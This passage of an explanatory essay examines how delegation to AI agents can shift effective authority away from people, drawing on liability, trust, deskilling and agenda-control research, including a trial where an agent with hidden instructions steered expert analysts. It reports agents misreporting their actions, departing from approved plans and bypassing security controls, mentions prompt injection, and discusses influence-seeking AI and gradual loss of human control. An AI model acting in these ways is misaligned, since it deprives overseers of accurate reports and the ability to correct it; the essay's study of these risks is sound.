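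The security researcher Johann Rehberger has applied Vaughan's idea to prompt injection, an attack in which someone hides instructions in a web page or email that an agent then follows. In *The Normalization of Deviance in AI* (2025), the programmer Simon Willison endorses the comparison and asks whether anyone will care about the weakness before it causes a major economic loss. A company that connects a vulnerable agent to its email and suffers no attack may conclude that the connection is safe, even though attackers may not have tried yet.

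This is an analogy, and the shuttle cases are limited as evidence because Vaughan started from a disaster and worked backwards. Many organisations relax a rule because it was too strict, and those cases are rarely studied. The idea explains how people can come to overlook a danger, but it doesn't let us predict which relaxed rule will lead to a disaster.

### Competition between firms that check and firms that don't

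Competition may force even a manager who understands all this to stop checking. Suppose two firms each place 100,000 orders a year through the same agent, with the costs from the earlier example. One spends $100,000 a year on checks. The other spends nothing on checks and runs a risk that costs an average of $1 million a year, but it has about a 61% chance of avoiding the disaster for five years. During that time it can charge lower prices and win customers, and the firm that checks may go out of business before any disaster hits the other.

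Limited liability makes this worse, because a firm can't lose more than it owns. If the careless firm has only $500,000, the $10 million disaster costs its owners an average of 50 cents an order, less than the $1 check. Skipping the check is then profitable for them even if they know the exact odds. Customers, suppliers and lenders bear the other $9.5 million.

This argument shows how competition could reward careless firms, but not how often it does. The outcome also depends on who pays for the harm. If the law held firms fully responsible and required them to insure, careful firms could have the advantage. An insurer that covered a thousand such firms would see about 100 disasters a year and could estimate the risk, which no single firm can do. It would have to charge a firm without checks about $1 million a year. If checks prevented nine disasters in ten, a careful firm would pay about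 $100,000 for insurance and $100,000 for checks, and could undercut its careless rival.

This works only if the insurer can tell whether the checks are real. The insurance also has to be compulsory, or customers have to insist on it, because a firm worth $500,000 has little reason to pay $1 million a year to protect other people. An insurer could also fail if the same fault hit most of its clients at once.

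The law on who pays for harm caused by AI agents is still unsettled. Herbosch (2025), in *Liability for AI Agents*, asks whether developers and deployers should be liable. An article on AIhub argues that the usual way of establishing fault fits agents badly because it assumes a human actor, decisions made in sequence and a traceable cause. If victims can't prove fault, careless firms keep their cost advantage.

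Customers can also push firms towards checking. A carmaker whose assembly line would stop if a supplier failed can require checks in the contract and inspect them, which a shopper buying a toaster can't do. Customer pressure is therefore probably strongest where a few large buyers bear the losses.

Tomašev and colleagues point out that a human may be cheaper than an agent for high-stakes work once the cost of rigorous monitoring is included. But the agent still looks cheaper to a firm that skips the monitoring.

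### Distrust after visible errors

Delegation also shrinks when people see an agent fail. In *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026) showed 577 Americans ten attempts by an AI tool to draw a diagram, of which one, three or five failed. The participants then bid for the chance to use the tool, with a 50-cent reward if it succeeded. Average bids were 27 cents after one failure, 24 cents after three and 21 cents after five.

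Errors lowered participants' bids only slightly. If the tool had kept succeeding at the rate they had just seen, the chance to use it would have been worth 45, 35 or 25 cents, depending on that rate. That value fell by 20 cents from the highest rate to the lowest, while bids fell by only 6 cents. The comparison is rough because participants had to write their own instructions for the tool and may have doubted that they could.

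Anthis and colleagues also expected failures on easy diagrams to put people off more than failures on hard ones, but they found no significant difference in the bids. This matters for safety because an absurd mistake on a simple task may be a useful warning about an agent, and people may not treat it as a warning.

The effect of an error may also fade quickly. In *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026), people who received advice from an AI system that they were confident was wrong seemed to pay less attention to its next recommendation. Once the researchers controlled for other differences, the effect was tiny and remained statistically significant on only one of three measures.

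Distrusting AI can also do harm. Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2023), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, found that radiologists gave AI predictions too little weight, and that seeing the predictions didn't improve their performance on average. A hospital that delegated less after every visible error could lose accuracy without becoming any safer from rare failures, because distrust limits only the kinds of failure that people see.

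### Groups that did better by delegating

A more positive reason for delegation to grow is that, in some experiments, groups can achieve more when their members act through agents. Most of these experiments use a game called the collective-risk dilemma. In the version used in *Delegation to artificial agents fosters prosocial behaviors in the collective risk dilemma* (Fernández Domingos, Terrucha and colleagues, 2022), six players start with 40 units of money each. In each of ten rounds, every player puts 0, 2 or 4 units into a common pot. If the pot reaches 120 units, everyone keeps the money they have left, so each player would like the others to contribute. Otherwise, there is a 90% chance that they all lose that money.

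When people played for themselves, 8 of 12 groups reached the target. When each player chose one of five simple agents to play for them, 13 of 15 groups did, and when players set an agent's rules themselves, 7 of 8 did. The researchers explain this by saying that an agent works as a commitment, because its owner can't get angry at a selfish player and stop contributing once the game starts. But with so few groups, the difference could easily be due to chance. Payoffs were also more unequal with agents, and most participants said they would rather play for themselves next time.

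*Humans program artificial delegates to accurately solve collective-risk dilemmas but lack precision* (Terrucha, Fernández Domingos and colleagues, 2025) reports mixed results from a larger experiment. In this one, 460 people played a similar game in groups of four, with the chance of losing everything lowered to 50%. When players could contribute only 0, 2 or 4 units, groups with agents contributed more but weren't significantly more likely to succeed. When players could contribute any whole number from 0 to 4, 91% of the groups without agents succeeded, and significantly fewer of those with agents did. People had good intentions but set up their agents imprecisely.

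Researchers can study whether delegation would spread in the long run using evolutionary models, in which individuals copy the strategies of those who do better. *Committing to the wrong artificial delegate in a collective-risk dilemma* (Terrucha, Fernández Domingos and colleagues, 2024) uses one such model to compare three populations that differ only in when people make mistakes. People who play for themselves can make mistakes in any round. Those who delegate can make them only beforehand, by choosing the wrong ready-made agent or by setting one up wrongly, and the agent then carries out its strategy without error.

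Ready-made agents led to more success than playing in person as long as the chance of a mistake was below about 45%. For agents that people programmed themselves, the limit was about 16%. When individuals in the model could choose whether to delegate, delegation tended to prevail, especially with ready-made agents.

These results are good evidence that delegation can help, but only for agents that can do very little. An agent that can pay only 0, 2 or 4 units can't cause a large loss. The agent in the model also never departs from its program, which excludes the failures that matter most here. Finally, strategies in the model spread according to their average payoff, which includes every possible loss, but real firms copy rivals whose results they can see, and those results will usually not include a disaster that happens once in a million orders.

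*Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence* (Han, Leibo and colleagues, 2026) also reviews contrary evidence about behaviour. In some experiments, people cooperated less with artificial agents than with other people. In others, delegating made dishonesty more likely. An agent that keeps its owner from giving up on the group may also make it easier for the owner to cheat.

### When more delegation is justified

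A good record justifies relying on an agent more when it could have revealed the failures that matter. It can reveal ordinary purchasing errors, because they happen often and someone notices when the wrong boxes arrive. An employee who stops checking for these errors after 499 good orders has good evidence that the agent rarely makes them, but she has learned almost nothing about failures that are too rare to have occurred, or that her company wouldn't notice or pay for.

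She can partly protect herself by using the largest possible loss in the checking rule instead of the usual loss. If no order can do more than $2,000 of damage, a $1 check is no longer worth its cost after 1,999 successes, which takes about a week at 2,000 orders a week. If an order can do $500,000 of damage, she needs 499,999 successes, which takes nearly five years. Properly checking such a large order would cost far more than $1, so in practice she would stop sooner. Still, the calculation shows why a week of good small orders is a poor reason to let an agent place large ones.

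However, the limit has to apply to the damage a purchase could cause as well as its price. A $2,000 spending limit would allow an agent to buy a $40 valve of the wrong type, which can shut down a factory.

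## When people approve decisions they no longer make

Even if an employee checks and confirms every order, effective authority can move to the agent, because most of the choosing happens before anyone asks for her approval.

### How effective authority moves

Suppose the factory needs to replace a broken pump. The agent selects the evidence by searching the suppliers and collecting prices, delivery times and reviews. If it leaves out the repair records, the employee won't learn that one brand fails every winter. The agent then frames the options. It can rank the pumps by purchase price or by their cost over ten years, and the two rankings may put different pumps first. It also sets a default by recommending one pump and filling in the order form. The employee reads the summary, finds nothing wrong and confirms the order.

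An employee asked to approve an AI agent's pump order can refuse, but confirming takes ten seconds and refusing means spending an afternoon comparing pumps. She would also need a reason to refuse, and the summary mostly contains reasons to buy the recommended pump. Political scientists call this kind of influence over the available options agenda control, and a log of who approved each order would not reveal it.

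Aghion and Tirole's model of a boss and a subordinate understates the problem. In the model, the boss chooses the project she prefers whenever she knows what the projects are worth. An employee who learns about the pumps from the agent's summary may feel just as well informed, but she will usually prefer the pump the agent prefers. The share of orders she studies properly is therefore a poor measure of the share she decides.

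An agent's choices during a task can change the result a lot. In *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths* (2026), researchers gave data-analysis agents opposing prior beliefs, and the agents reported different, often opposite, conclusions from the same data. Even without such instructions, an agent may choose for arbitrary reasons. Nesta, a British innovation foundation, asked an agent to estimate average effects from a survey. The agent reported effects for individuals whenever it worked in the programming language R, but effects for the population when it worked in Python, because each language's popular software libraries favour a different method. Neither choice was wrong, but the agent didn't base it on the research question.

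In another of Nesta's tests, the agent's modelling choices changed the main estimate by up to 100%. Nesta's analysts had concluded that the model's assumptions didn't hold, but the agent didn't reach that conclusion in any run. A manager who saw only the final estimate wouldn't have known about either problem.

### A trial with 50 expert analysts

Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts' judgment calls* (2026) observes that people usually assume experts who use an agent still make the decisions that matter. Herdagdelen, Joren and Tamkin tested this assumption in *Who's Aligned to Whom?*, a randomised trial with 50 practitioners of causal inference, the branch of statistics that estimates what causes what. Each spent about an hour using Claude Code to analyse data from a fictional farming cooperative that ran an advisory programme for its members, then recommended whether to expand or discontinue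 the programme.

Along the way, they had to make four analytical decisions, each with two defensible options. Turner (2026), in *AI advice and expert judgment*, lists them:

- They could measure success by crop yield per hectare or by yield relative to operating costs.
- They could compare the farms' results after adjusting for other differences, or compare how much the results had changed over time.
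- They could assess the programme for all members or only for the farms that had enrolled.
- They could count every farm equally or give more weight to farms that produced more.

For each participant, a coin flip set which option the agent would favour on each decision, and another did the same for the final recommendation. The participants didn't know this. According to KIberblick's *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (2026), the agent had hidden instructions to argue honestly, never falsify data, and change its position if the data clearly contradicted it.

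On the four analytical decisions, participants chose the agent's option 86% of the time, against 50% by chance. Because a coin had picked the agent's side, the excess can't be explained by experts and agent independently recognising the better option. The researchers had also registered four effects that they would estimate:

| What the agent's lean might affect | Estimated effect, in percentage points | p-value |
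|---|---|---|
| Which option people chose on the four analytical decisions | 72 | Below 0.001 |
| Whether people switched after taking a side | 53 | Below 0.001 |
| Which final recommendation people made | 17 | 0.069 |
| Whether people recommended a policy that their own estimate contradicted | 23 | 0.110 |

A p-value is the probability of seeing an effect at least this large if there were no real effect, and researchers usually require it to be below 0.05. People chose an option about 86% of the time when the agent favoured it and about 14% of the time when it favoured the other one, a difference of 72 points.

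The last two results in the table could be due to chance, or they could be real effects that the trial was too small to confirm, since each participant made only one recommendation. People may also resist more when an agent argues directly for a conclusion.

But the agent may not need to argue for a conclusion if it can influence the steps before it. The way the agent leaned on the four analytical decisions correctly predicted 82% of the final recommendations, whereas always guessing the more common recommendation would have been right 61% of the time. The researchers call this analysis exploratory, and 50 people is a small sample, so it needs repeating. Still, it makes sense that whoever picks the measure of success strongly influences whether a programme looks successful.

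In KIberblick, the agent stated its preference before the participant had taken a position in 77% of decisions, and many participants probably hadn't formed a view yet. In 39% of decisions, participants neither took a position nor asked about alternatives. When they held a view and the agent disagreed, they switched 60% of the time. The agent rarely explained why a competent expert might choose the other option.

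Afterwards, participants remembered most of their decisions accurately, and 52% rated the recommendation as more their own than the agent's. When they justified their choices, 77% repeated the agent's arguments, sometimes nearly word for word, and only 15% mentioned the agent in any answer. The 15% figure is weaker evidence of hidden influence than it looks, because people asked to justify a choice usually give reasons without saying who suggested them. However, nobody suspected that the agent's position had been set in advance, and those who always followed it were as confident as everyone else.

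Some of this would probably happen without AI. The Transmitter describes an experiment in which researchers showed estate agents listings with manipulated prices. Those prices influenced the estate agents' valuations as much as they influenced students' valuations, but the estate agents mostly denied being influenced, while the students admitted it.

The trial also had features that may have increased the effect. The researchers told the agent to take sides and tested only one task, and the participants knew the statistics but not the subject. Nearly a third had at most two years of experience in analysis. Someone who has bought pumps for twenty years might defer to the agent less often. But an agent without those instructions isn't neutral either. When the researchers ran one, it picked the same five options in 91% of runs. Another weakness is that the researchers registered their plan only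 after 17 participants had started.

### Deferring on a question with no right answer

Researchers usually measure over-reliance by counting how often people accept wrong advice, but they can't do that here because both options were defensible. An analyst who measures yield per hectare because the agent made a good case for it has done nothing wrong, and may have saved an hour. Herdagdelen and colleagues don't claim to know whether participants were persuaded or just went along.

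Any harm comes from what other people infer from the expert's approval. Suppose ten analysts work on the same question and would split five to five on their own, which would show their manager that the question was open. If they all use an agent that favours the first option, and follow it 86% of the time, eight or nine of them will choose that option. The manager may then conclude that the analysts agree, even though they have mostly heard the same argument.

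Reviewing the work for mistakes won't help, because it has none. Turner suggests having the agent state its choices and explain why a competent analyst might choose differently. An analyst could also write down a preference before asking the agent. Both take little effort, though people may read the opposing argument as carelessly as the first one.

The same problem can build up in a purchasing department. Buying either the cheaper pump or the durable one is reasonable. But if an agent leans towards cheaper equipment in a hundred purchases, it has decided how often the factory will break down, and nobody at the company has discussed that.

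### Personal decisions in 1.5 million conversations

People also ask AI systems to make choices for them outright. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, January 2026) reports on about 1.5 million conversations from the consumer site Claude.ai, which Anthropic collected over one week in December 2025. In most of them, the chatbot gives advice or drafts text, and the user still has to act on it. The researchers looked for three kinds of what they call "disempowerment", where a conversation could lead people to hold less accurate beliefs, make value judgements that aren't really theirs, or act in ways that don't fit their values.

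| Category | Example | Severe potential |
|---|---|---|
| Reality distortion | Claude confirms a user's self-diagnosis without caveats | About 1 in 1,300 conversations |
| Value judgement distortion | Claude tells a user what to prioritise in a relationship | About 1 in 2,100 |
| Action distortion | Claude drafts a confrontational message, which the user sends unchanged | About 1 in 6,000 |

Severe potential was rare. The most common category appeared in fewer than 1 in 1,000 conversations, and the rarest in more than 1 in 10,000. Mild cases were much more common, at between 1 in 50 and 1 in 70. A Claude model set aside purely technical conversations and rated the rest, and the researchers checked its ratings against human labels.

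The researchers rated conversations for their potential to distort someone's beliefs, values or actions, and they usually couldn't see what the person did next. The rates overstate actual harm if most users ignored what Claude wrote. They could also miss harm that builds up over many conversations, because the study looked at each conversation separately.

Even so, a million conversations at these rates would include about 770 with severe potential for reality distortion. The researchers also found that the risk depends strongly on the subject, with disempowerment potential in about 9.5% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle, 1.2% of those on business and finance, and almost none of those on software. The study is much better evidence about personal decisions than about purchasing.

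Sharma and colleagues count asking an AI for help, or deferring to it, as disempowering only if it leads people to believe false things, adopt values that aren't their own or act in ways that don't fit their values. In the conversations that worried them, users usually asked Claude what to do and accepted the answer with little resistance.

Conversations with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment also received more thumbs-up ratings than average. Ratings fell below average when there were signs that someone had acted on Claude's value judgements or sent messages Claude had written, and some of these users wrote that they regretted it. But people who seemed to have adopted a false belief and acted on it kept giving good ratings. User ratings are therefore a poor warning sign, although people who leave ratings may not be typical.

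This also matters for training, because developers use human ratings to teach models which answers people prefer. Sharma and colleagues tested a preference model, which predicts such ratings. Its developers had trained it to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers, but it sometimes gave the more disempowering answer a higher score.

Moderate and severe potential became more common in rated conversations between late 2024 and late 2025. Anthropic can't say why. People may have started asking for more personal advice, or the models may have improved enough that people had fewer basic failures to complain about, which would make other problems a larger share of the ratings.

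### Whether people can take a decision back

A company can revoke its agent's authority in a minute, but that helps little if its purchasing staff have forgotten how to judge a pump or never learned.

In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue that supervising agents weakens the skills it requires. They build on an "irony of automation" that Lisanne Bainbridge described in 1983, in which operators practise less as machines do more, yet must take over in the hardest situations. They add that people who approve a long series of requests stop paying attention, and that new workers may never learn the job well enough to correct an agent. Their position paper relies heavily on studies of older automation and chatbots, and doesn't measure what happens to people who supervise agents for years.

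The best-known direct evidence on skill loss is the medical study mentioned earlier, *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025). The researchers compared colonoscopies done without AI at four Polish centres in the three months before and the three months after the centres introduced AI that points out possible growths. The 19 experienced doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4% of the earlier examinations and 22.4% of the later ones, a fall of about a fifth.

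The study was observational, so other changes between the two periods, such as in the mix of patients or the doctors' workload, could have contributed. This is a serious possibility because doctors who had the AI switched on in the later period found adenomas in 25.3% of examinations, which is also below the original rate. Randomised trials have generally found that such systems increase detection, so the later patients may have had fewer adenomas. Or the doctors may have become worse and the AI made up for only part of the decline. Three months is a short time for an experienced doctor to lose a skill, so they may instead have lost a habit of searching carefully, which might come back sooner than a skill would.

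A randomised experiment supports the related worry that people who rely on AI don't learn in the first place. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (2026), Shen and Tamkin had 52 programmers work with a software library they didn't know. Those with an AI assistant averaged 50% on a quiz afterwards, compared with 67% for those without. Participants who asked the assistant for explanations tended to do better than those who let it write the code, though they may have been more curious to begin with.

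Other evidence points the opposite way. Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond (2025), in *Generative AI at Work*, studied 5,172 customer-support workers, many of whom got an AI system that suggested replies. During outages, workers who had used the system still did better than before they got it. They seem to have learned from its suggestions, which it based on successful colleagues' conversations.

These findings may be compatible, because the support workers read each suggestion and decided whether to use it, which gave them practice. An employee who confirms orders that an agent has already filled in gets less practice, and one who turns on auto-approve gets none. If this explanation is right, skill loss depends on how a company uses AI, and it should be worst in the late stages of delegation, which researchers have studied least.

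Doing worse while using AI is a separate problem from losing skill. The Transmitter also describes a study of 50 professional mammogram readers, in which the six most skilled found fewer of the difficult cancers when they used a computer aid. The aid may have distracted them, but they could still have been as good as ever without it. A company can fix that problem by switching the system off. Skill loss is worse because people would still need retraining, and nobody yet knows how long that takes after years of using agents.

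### What supervisors notice

Even a skilled supervisor can correct only the errors she notices. For *Babysitting AI Agents*, a study of how people supervise agents, Mittal, Neville and colleagues (2026) searched 163,487 Reddit posts for complaints about how an agent had handled a task. They sorted the 6,623 failures they found into 23 types. In 11.5% of the failures, the agent departed from the expected course of work, such as a plan the user had approved. In another 10.3%, it misreported its actions, for instance by claiming to have updated a file it hadn't touched.

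Approval is worth little when what happens differs from what the person approved. Mitchell and colleagues cite research in which experienced developers treated an agent's plan as a reliable guide to what it would do. This is usually a sensible shortcut, but it fails when the agent departs from its plan.

Reddit posts can't show how often agents fail, since people write about unusual or annoying experiences. The researchers therefore also asked 73 experienced users to rate realistic examples of the failures. The failures that users rated most severe were also the ones they rated hardest to notice. Only 5 of 17 people said they had experienced an agent bypassing a security control, while 13 of 16 said they had experienced excessive flattery. A disabled security check may not be visible on the screen the way flattery is, so the count of 5 could be too low.

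The ratings are opinions, and only 14 to 17 people rated each type of failure. They may also have rated hard-to-notice failures as more severe partly because a failure seems worse if it could continue for months before anyone sees it. Still, if severe failures really are harder to notice, people learn more about minor failures than about serious ones. Only 36 of the 73 people could describe a specific failure when first asked, so even visible failures may not be remembered for long.

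People who approve agents' decisions also have too much to read. Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026) estimate in *How employment is changing at Anthropic* that non-technical staff would need half their working week to read everything their agents produce. By August 2026, the company's interactive agents were working six hours for every hour its employees worked. Employees have responded by building tools that help them monitor the agents.

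### Watching selectively

One could reply that nobody should read everything, just as a manager doesn't approve every sentence an employee writes. Laurynas Adomaitis of the Swedish research institute RISE argues that people should step in at the right level and the right time. Experienced Claude Code users seem to do this already, since they use auto-approve more but also interrupt more often. Anthropic concluded from its usage study that requiring people to approve every action would slow work down without necessarily making it safer. Some Reddit complaints in the study by Mittal and colleagues were about agents that asked for permission too often.

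This reply is right about small steps, because someone who confirms three hundred harmless commands has less attention left for the dangerous one. However, a supervisor who monitors selectively needs a signal to know when to look. A crashed program provides one, but a false report that the work is finished may not. In Anthropic's trial, there was no error that could have produced a signal.

For open questions, a company can instead choose which decisions a person will make and have her make them before the agent starts. The employee could decide that pumps should be cheap to run over ten years, and the agent could then place hundreds of orders by that rule. She would have more say in what the company buys, even though she would approve fewer orders. She would still have to check that the agent followed the rule. Passi and Singh (2026) point out in *The Oversight Fallacy* that giving an agent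 a goal also gives it room to decide how to pursue it.

The company could copy the trial to find out who is deciding. When two pumps are equally good, it could flip a coin to choose which one the agent recommends, then record which one the employee buys. Over enough orders, her purchases should match the recommendation about half the time if it has no effect. If they match nine times in ten, the agent is making most of these decisions, even if she has read every summary.

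## How many small handovers could add up to a loss of collective control

A company that finds its AI agent is choosing the pumps can take that decision back. Some researchers worry that a whole society could lose this ability, even if every organisation had a good reason for handing over its decisions. Nobody has observed such a loss of control. The projection rests on arguments about incentives and a few formal models, and the existing evidence concerns only individual steps of the argument.

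### Three versions of the argument

Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, gave an influential version of this argument in *What Failure Looks Like* (2019), which the economist Robin Hanson quotes at length in *Agency Failure AI Apocalypse?*. Christiano starts by distinguishing goals that are easy to measure from goals that aren't. A campaign that wants Bob to vote for Alice can try many ways of persuading him and keep the ones that work, but it can't use trial and error to help him work out whether voting for Alice would lead to the kind of society he wants.

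Machine learning makes trial and error much more powerful, so Christiano expects society to keep getting better at pursuing what it can measure. Companies would profit by manipulating their customers, and police forces would reduce complaints while giving people a false sense of security. There might never be a moment when everyone agrees that things have gone wrong.

Christiano also describes a more violent ending. Training might produce systems that seek influence, because influence is useful for many different goals. They would behave well for as long as that helped them gain influence. If enough of society came to depend on them, people might be unable to recover when many of them failed at once.

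*Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) describes two ways AI could cause a catastrophe from which humanity never recovers. On the "decisive" route, the cause is an abrupt event, such as a takeover by a superintelligent system. On the "accumulative" route, smaller harms weaken society over time until some trigger makes it collapse. In the paper's main scenario, these harms include manipulation, security threats, surveillance, economic disruption and rights violations. A country with working banks and trusted officials might survive a large cyberattack, but after ten years of such harms, the same attack would ruin it.

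In this account, delegation is only one way for a society to become fragile, since disinformation could weaken it without anyone handing over a decision. Kasirzadeh also leaves open how to tell when the harms have reached a critical level, which makes the hypothesis hard to test in advance.

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that people could lose influence over society simply because AI becomes a cheaper or better alternative to them in almost every role. This could happen without a triggering event or an AI system that seeks power. Of the three accounts, this one is the most directly about delegation.

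### Economies, states and cultures that need people

Kulveit and colleagues claim that economies, states and cultures serve people fairly well today, though far from perfectly. People keep them that way partly on purpose, by voting and choosing what to buy. But these systems also depend on people to work, pay taxes and pass on ideas. That dependence gives people bargaining power, even if they never consciously use it.

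Manufacturers pay wages because they need workers, and those wages give other firms a reason to make things that workers want. If AI does most of the work, wages will probably become a smaller share of income, and firms will earn more by serving whoever has the money. Suppose households make $60 of $100 in total purchases today. Later, total purchases grow to $300, but households still spend $60, and companies' AI systems make most of the other purchases. Households can still buy as much as before, but their share of purchases has fallen from 60% to 20%, so their choices have less influence on what firms make.

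A government that depends on income tax has a reason to keep its citizens healthy, educated and employed. It also needs officials who will carry out its policies and soldiers who will follow its orders. A government that taxed AI profits instead, and used AI for administration and policing, would need its citizens much less. Kulveit and colleagues compare this to rentier states, which depend on income from oil or other natural resources and are often less accountable to their people.

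This comparison is some of the best historical evidence for the argument, but political scientists still disagree about how much resource wealth harms democracy. Norway was a democracy before it found oil and has remained one since, so institutions can outlast some of the conditions that helped create them. The essay *Democracy isn't ready for the AI revolution* describes how industrialisation gave citizens ways to exert pressure by refusing to cooperate, such as strikes, but notes that there is no single accepted theory of what caused democracy. If states' need for their citizens was only one cause among several, losing it may do less damage than Kulveit and colleagues fear.

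Culture has also depended on people, because ideas could spread only if people adopted them and passed them on. An idea that badly harmed everyone who held it would tend to run out of followers. This check was never very strong, since people have spread plenty of destructive ideas without AI. It becomes weaker once AI systems write, recommend and discuss much of what people read, because ideas can then spread with less help from people.

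People who lose influence in one of these systems could try to regain it through another. For example, workers who lost their wages could vote for a tax on AI profits. But the companies earning those profits could spend some of them on lobbying and on winning over the public, and a government that relied on these companies for revenue might hesitate to tax them more. If the companies defeated the tax, they would have even more money for the next campaign. Kulveit and colleagues use this argument to answer the objection that people would notice the problem and stop it.

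The same feedback could also help people. If a government taxed AI profits early and paid the money to citizens, households would have more buying power and a strong reason to defend the tax. Kulveit and colleagues show how the harmful loop could work, but not that it would be stronger than the helpful one, and the outcome may depend heavily on which starts first.

Competition makes the early steps hard for both governments and firms to avoid. An earlier paper, *Harms from Increasingly Agentic Algorithmic Systems* (2023), points out that each party may find its own contribution to the risk too small to worry about. It also stresses that people decide whether to give up power, so the outcome isn't inevitable.

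The process could start before AI can replace people outright. Sharma and colleagues expect that people working alone will first have to compete with people who work with AI assistants. If people with assistants are more productive but their work reflects their values less well, economically important work could drift away from what people want while people are still doing part of it.

### Counting who can settle a decision

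Moon and Boudreaux (2026), of the American policy research organisation RAND, try to make this kind of loss measurable in *A Formal Model of How Artificial Intelligence Erodes Human Agency*. They use social choice theory, the mathematics of how groups make decisions.

Their basic unit is the decisive coalition, a group whose agreement is enough to settle a collective decision. (This sense of "decisive" is unrelated to Kasirzadeh's "decisive" risks.) A decisive coalition is minimal if losing any member would make it no longer decisive. In a related formal setting, *Impossibility in Belief Merging* (2016) calls a member who is decisive alone a dictator.

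Suppose a manufacturer has a five-member investment committee that decides by majority vote. Any three members who agree can settle a decision, and there are ten possible groups of three. The company then replaces members with AI agents, one at a time, and gives each agent a vote.

| AI members | All-human minimal coalitions | Mixed | All-AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 4 | 6 | 0 |
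| 2 | 1 | 9 | 0 |
| 3 | 0 | 9 | 1 |
| 4 | 0 | 6 | 4 |
| 5 | 0 | 0 | 10 |

If two of the committee's five members are AI agents, the three people can still outvote them, but only if all three agree. With three AI members, the agents can decide any vote by themselves, and the people need at least one agent's support to win. The number of possible all-human majorities falls most with the first replacement, when four of the five members are still human and the committee may not feel very different.

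Moon and Boudreaux propose three metrics: the distribution of decisive coalitions, the size of the minimal ones, and who belongs to them. In this example only membership changes, since there are always ten minimal coalitions of three members. Someone who tracked only their number and size would miss the change.

The committee also illustrates the three ways in which Moon and Boudreaux expect AI to reduce human agency. In their terms, AI enfranchisement means giving agents a vote, and human disenfranchisement means that fewer people take part. If two of the five members retire and nobody replaces them, the committee is still entirely human, but two people can settle a decision that used to need three.

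As in the pump example, AI agents can control the agenda without having a vote. If an agent leaves the best factory site off the list, the committee can't choose it, even though all ten minimal coalitions consist only of humans. *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* (2026) traces the concept of agenda control to Bachrach and Baratz in 1962. To detect agenda control, a company would have to ask which outcomes a group of people could bring about, including ones that never came up for a vote.

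### What the model proves about irreversibility

The model has a terminal state in which a single minimal coalition is decisive for every choice. By definition, a group can then settle a choice only if it includes that whole coalition, so any member can block a decision and no one outside has any influence.

That follows from the mathematics, but it doesn't by itself mean people have lost power to AI. Five people who make every decision unanimously, for example, also form a single minimal coalition. The terminal state is a loss of human control only if AI systems belong to the coalition or control what it can choose.

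The mathematics also doesn't make the state permanent. If the investment committee had three AI members, the company's directors could dismiss them the next day. Whether they could do so in practice depends on things outside the committee, such as who appoints the directors and whether anyone else can do the committee's work.

Boudreaux's *Will We Know If AI Takes Over?* (RAND, 2026) gives three reasons why people might be unable to regain control. AI systems would have to agree to give power back, people might no longer have the skills to use it, and removing AI from so many organisations would be very expensive. All three are plausible, but they are assumptions, and each would need its own evidence. The evidence on skills, for example, is limited and mixed.

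*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* distinguishes how much influence people have at a given time from the probability that they will keep or regain it. A country whose hospitals all depend on AI may have little influence over treatment this year, but it could have a good chance of regaining that influence if it still trains doctors, so dependence alone doesn't amount to permanent disempowerment.

*AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse* (Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar, 2026) presents a formal model of how a loss of knowledge could become hard to reverse. In the model, a good decision requires both general knowledge that a community shares and knowledge of one's own situation. Agents that give good advice leave people with less reason to learn. Because people's learning also adds to the shared knowledge, that knowledge shrinks too.

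According to a summary from the MIT Stone Center, moderately accurate AI can leave people better off in this model, while very accurate agents do more harm than good. The model also has a tipping point in the amount of shared knowledge. The harm from very accurate agents would presumably be smaller if AI systems themselves added enough to that knowledge. These results are theoretical, and they are not evidence that any real society is near a tipping point.

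### Influence that coalition counts miss

Counting coalitions treats all members as voting independently, but AI members may not. *Power and Freedom in Mechanisms* (2025) explains that economists often measure voting power by the probability that a member's vote decides the outcome. If all five committee members vote independently and are equally likely to vote either way, each is decisive whenever the other four split evenly, which happens 37.5% of the time.

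Now suppose that two members are agents running on the same model and always vote alike. The pair is decisive 75% of the time, whenever the three people don't all agree. Each person is now decisive only 25% of the time. The table above would be the same in both cases.

The counts also don't show who influenced the voters. In the trial by Herdagdelen and colleagues, experts took the agent's side on 86% of analytical decisions. If five committee members each followed a shared agent that often, independently of one another, the majority would side with the agent about 98% of the time, even though all the coalitions would still be human. This is only an illustration, since real committee members discuss their votes and may face less evenly balanced options. But it shows how influence over individuals can become larger in a group.

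The coalition metrics therefore mostly measure formal authority. To assess effective authority, Boudreaux suggests asking how often people override AI recommendations, how much time they have to decide, and how many kinds of decision the AI handles. The override rate is hard to interpret because it falls both when the agent gets better and when people stop paying attention. The planted proposals that Pistillo and colleagues suggest would help distinguish between these two causes.

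Moon and Boudreaux recommend that developers test new models for their effect on human decision-making, as they already do for dangerous capabilities. RAND is working on "agency audits" for this purpose. Moon and Boudreaux also recommend tracking the membership of decisive coalitions over time and setting minimum levels of human participation in areas such as government, the military and critical infrastructure.

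Requiring a minimum level of human participation can protect less than it seems to. If three of five members are agents and the company raises the majority to four votes, no decision can pass without at least one person's support. The two people can block any decision by voting together, but they can't pass one without agents. For example, they could veto a proposed factory site, which is useful, but they couldn't choose where to build without the support of two agents.

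The last of the four recommendations is for organisations to check whether they could restore human decision-making if they had to. It may be the most valuable, because such a check would test the assumption about irreversibility, which can't be proved from the model.

### Whether the losses would outgrow the gains

Hanson's objection to Christiano draws on the large economics literature about what happens when someone (the principal) pays an agent to act for them. Agents who know things their principal doesn't can exploit this, so the principal gets less than a perfect agent would deliver. In *Agency Failure AI Apocalypse?*, Hanson argues that such losses should grow roughly in line with the value of the work. Suppose agents produce $100 of value and the principal loses $10 of it. If better agents produce $200, the principal should lose about $20, and be twice as well off. To be worse off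 than before, the principal would have to lose more than $110.

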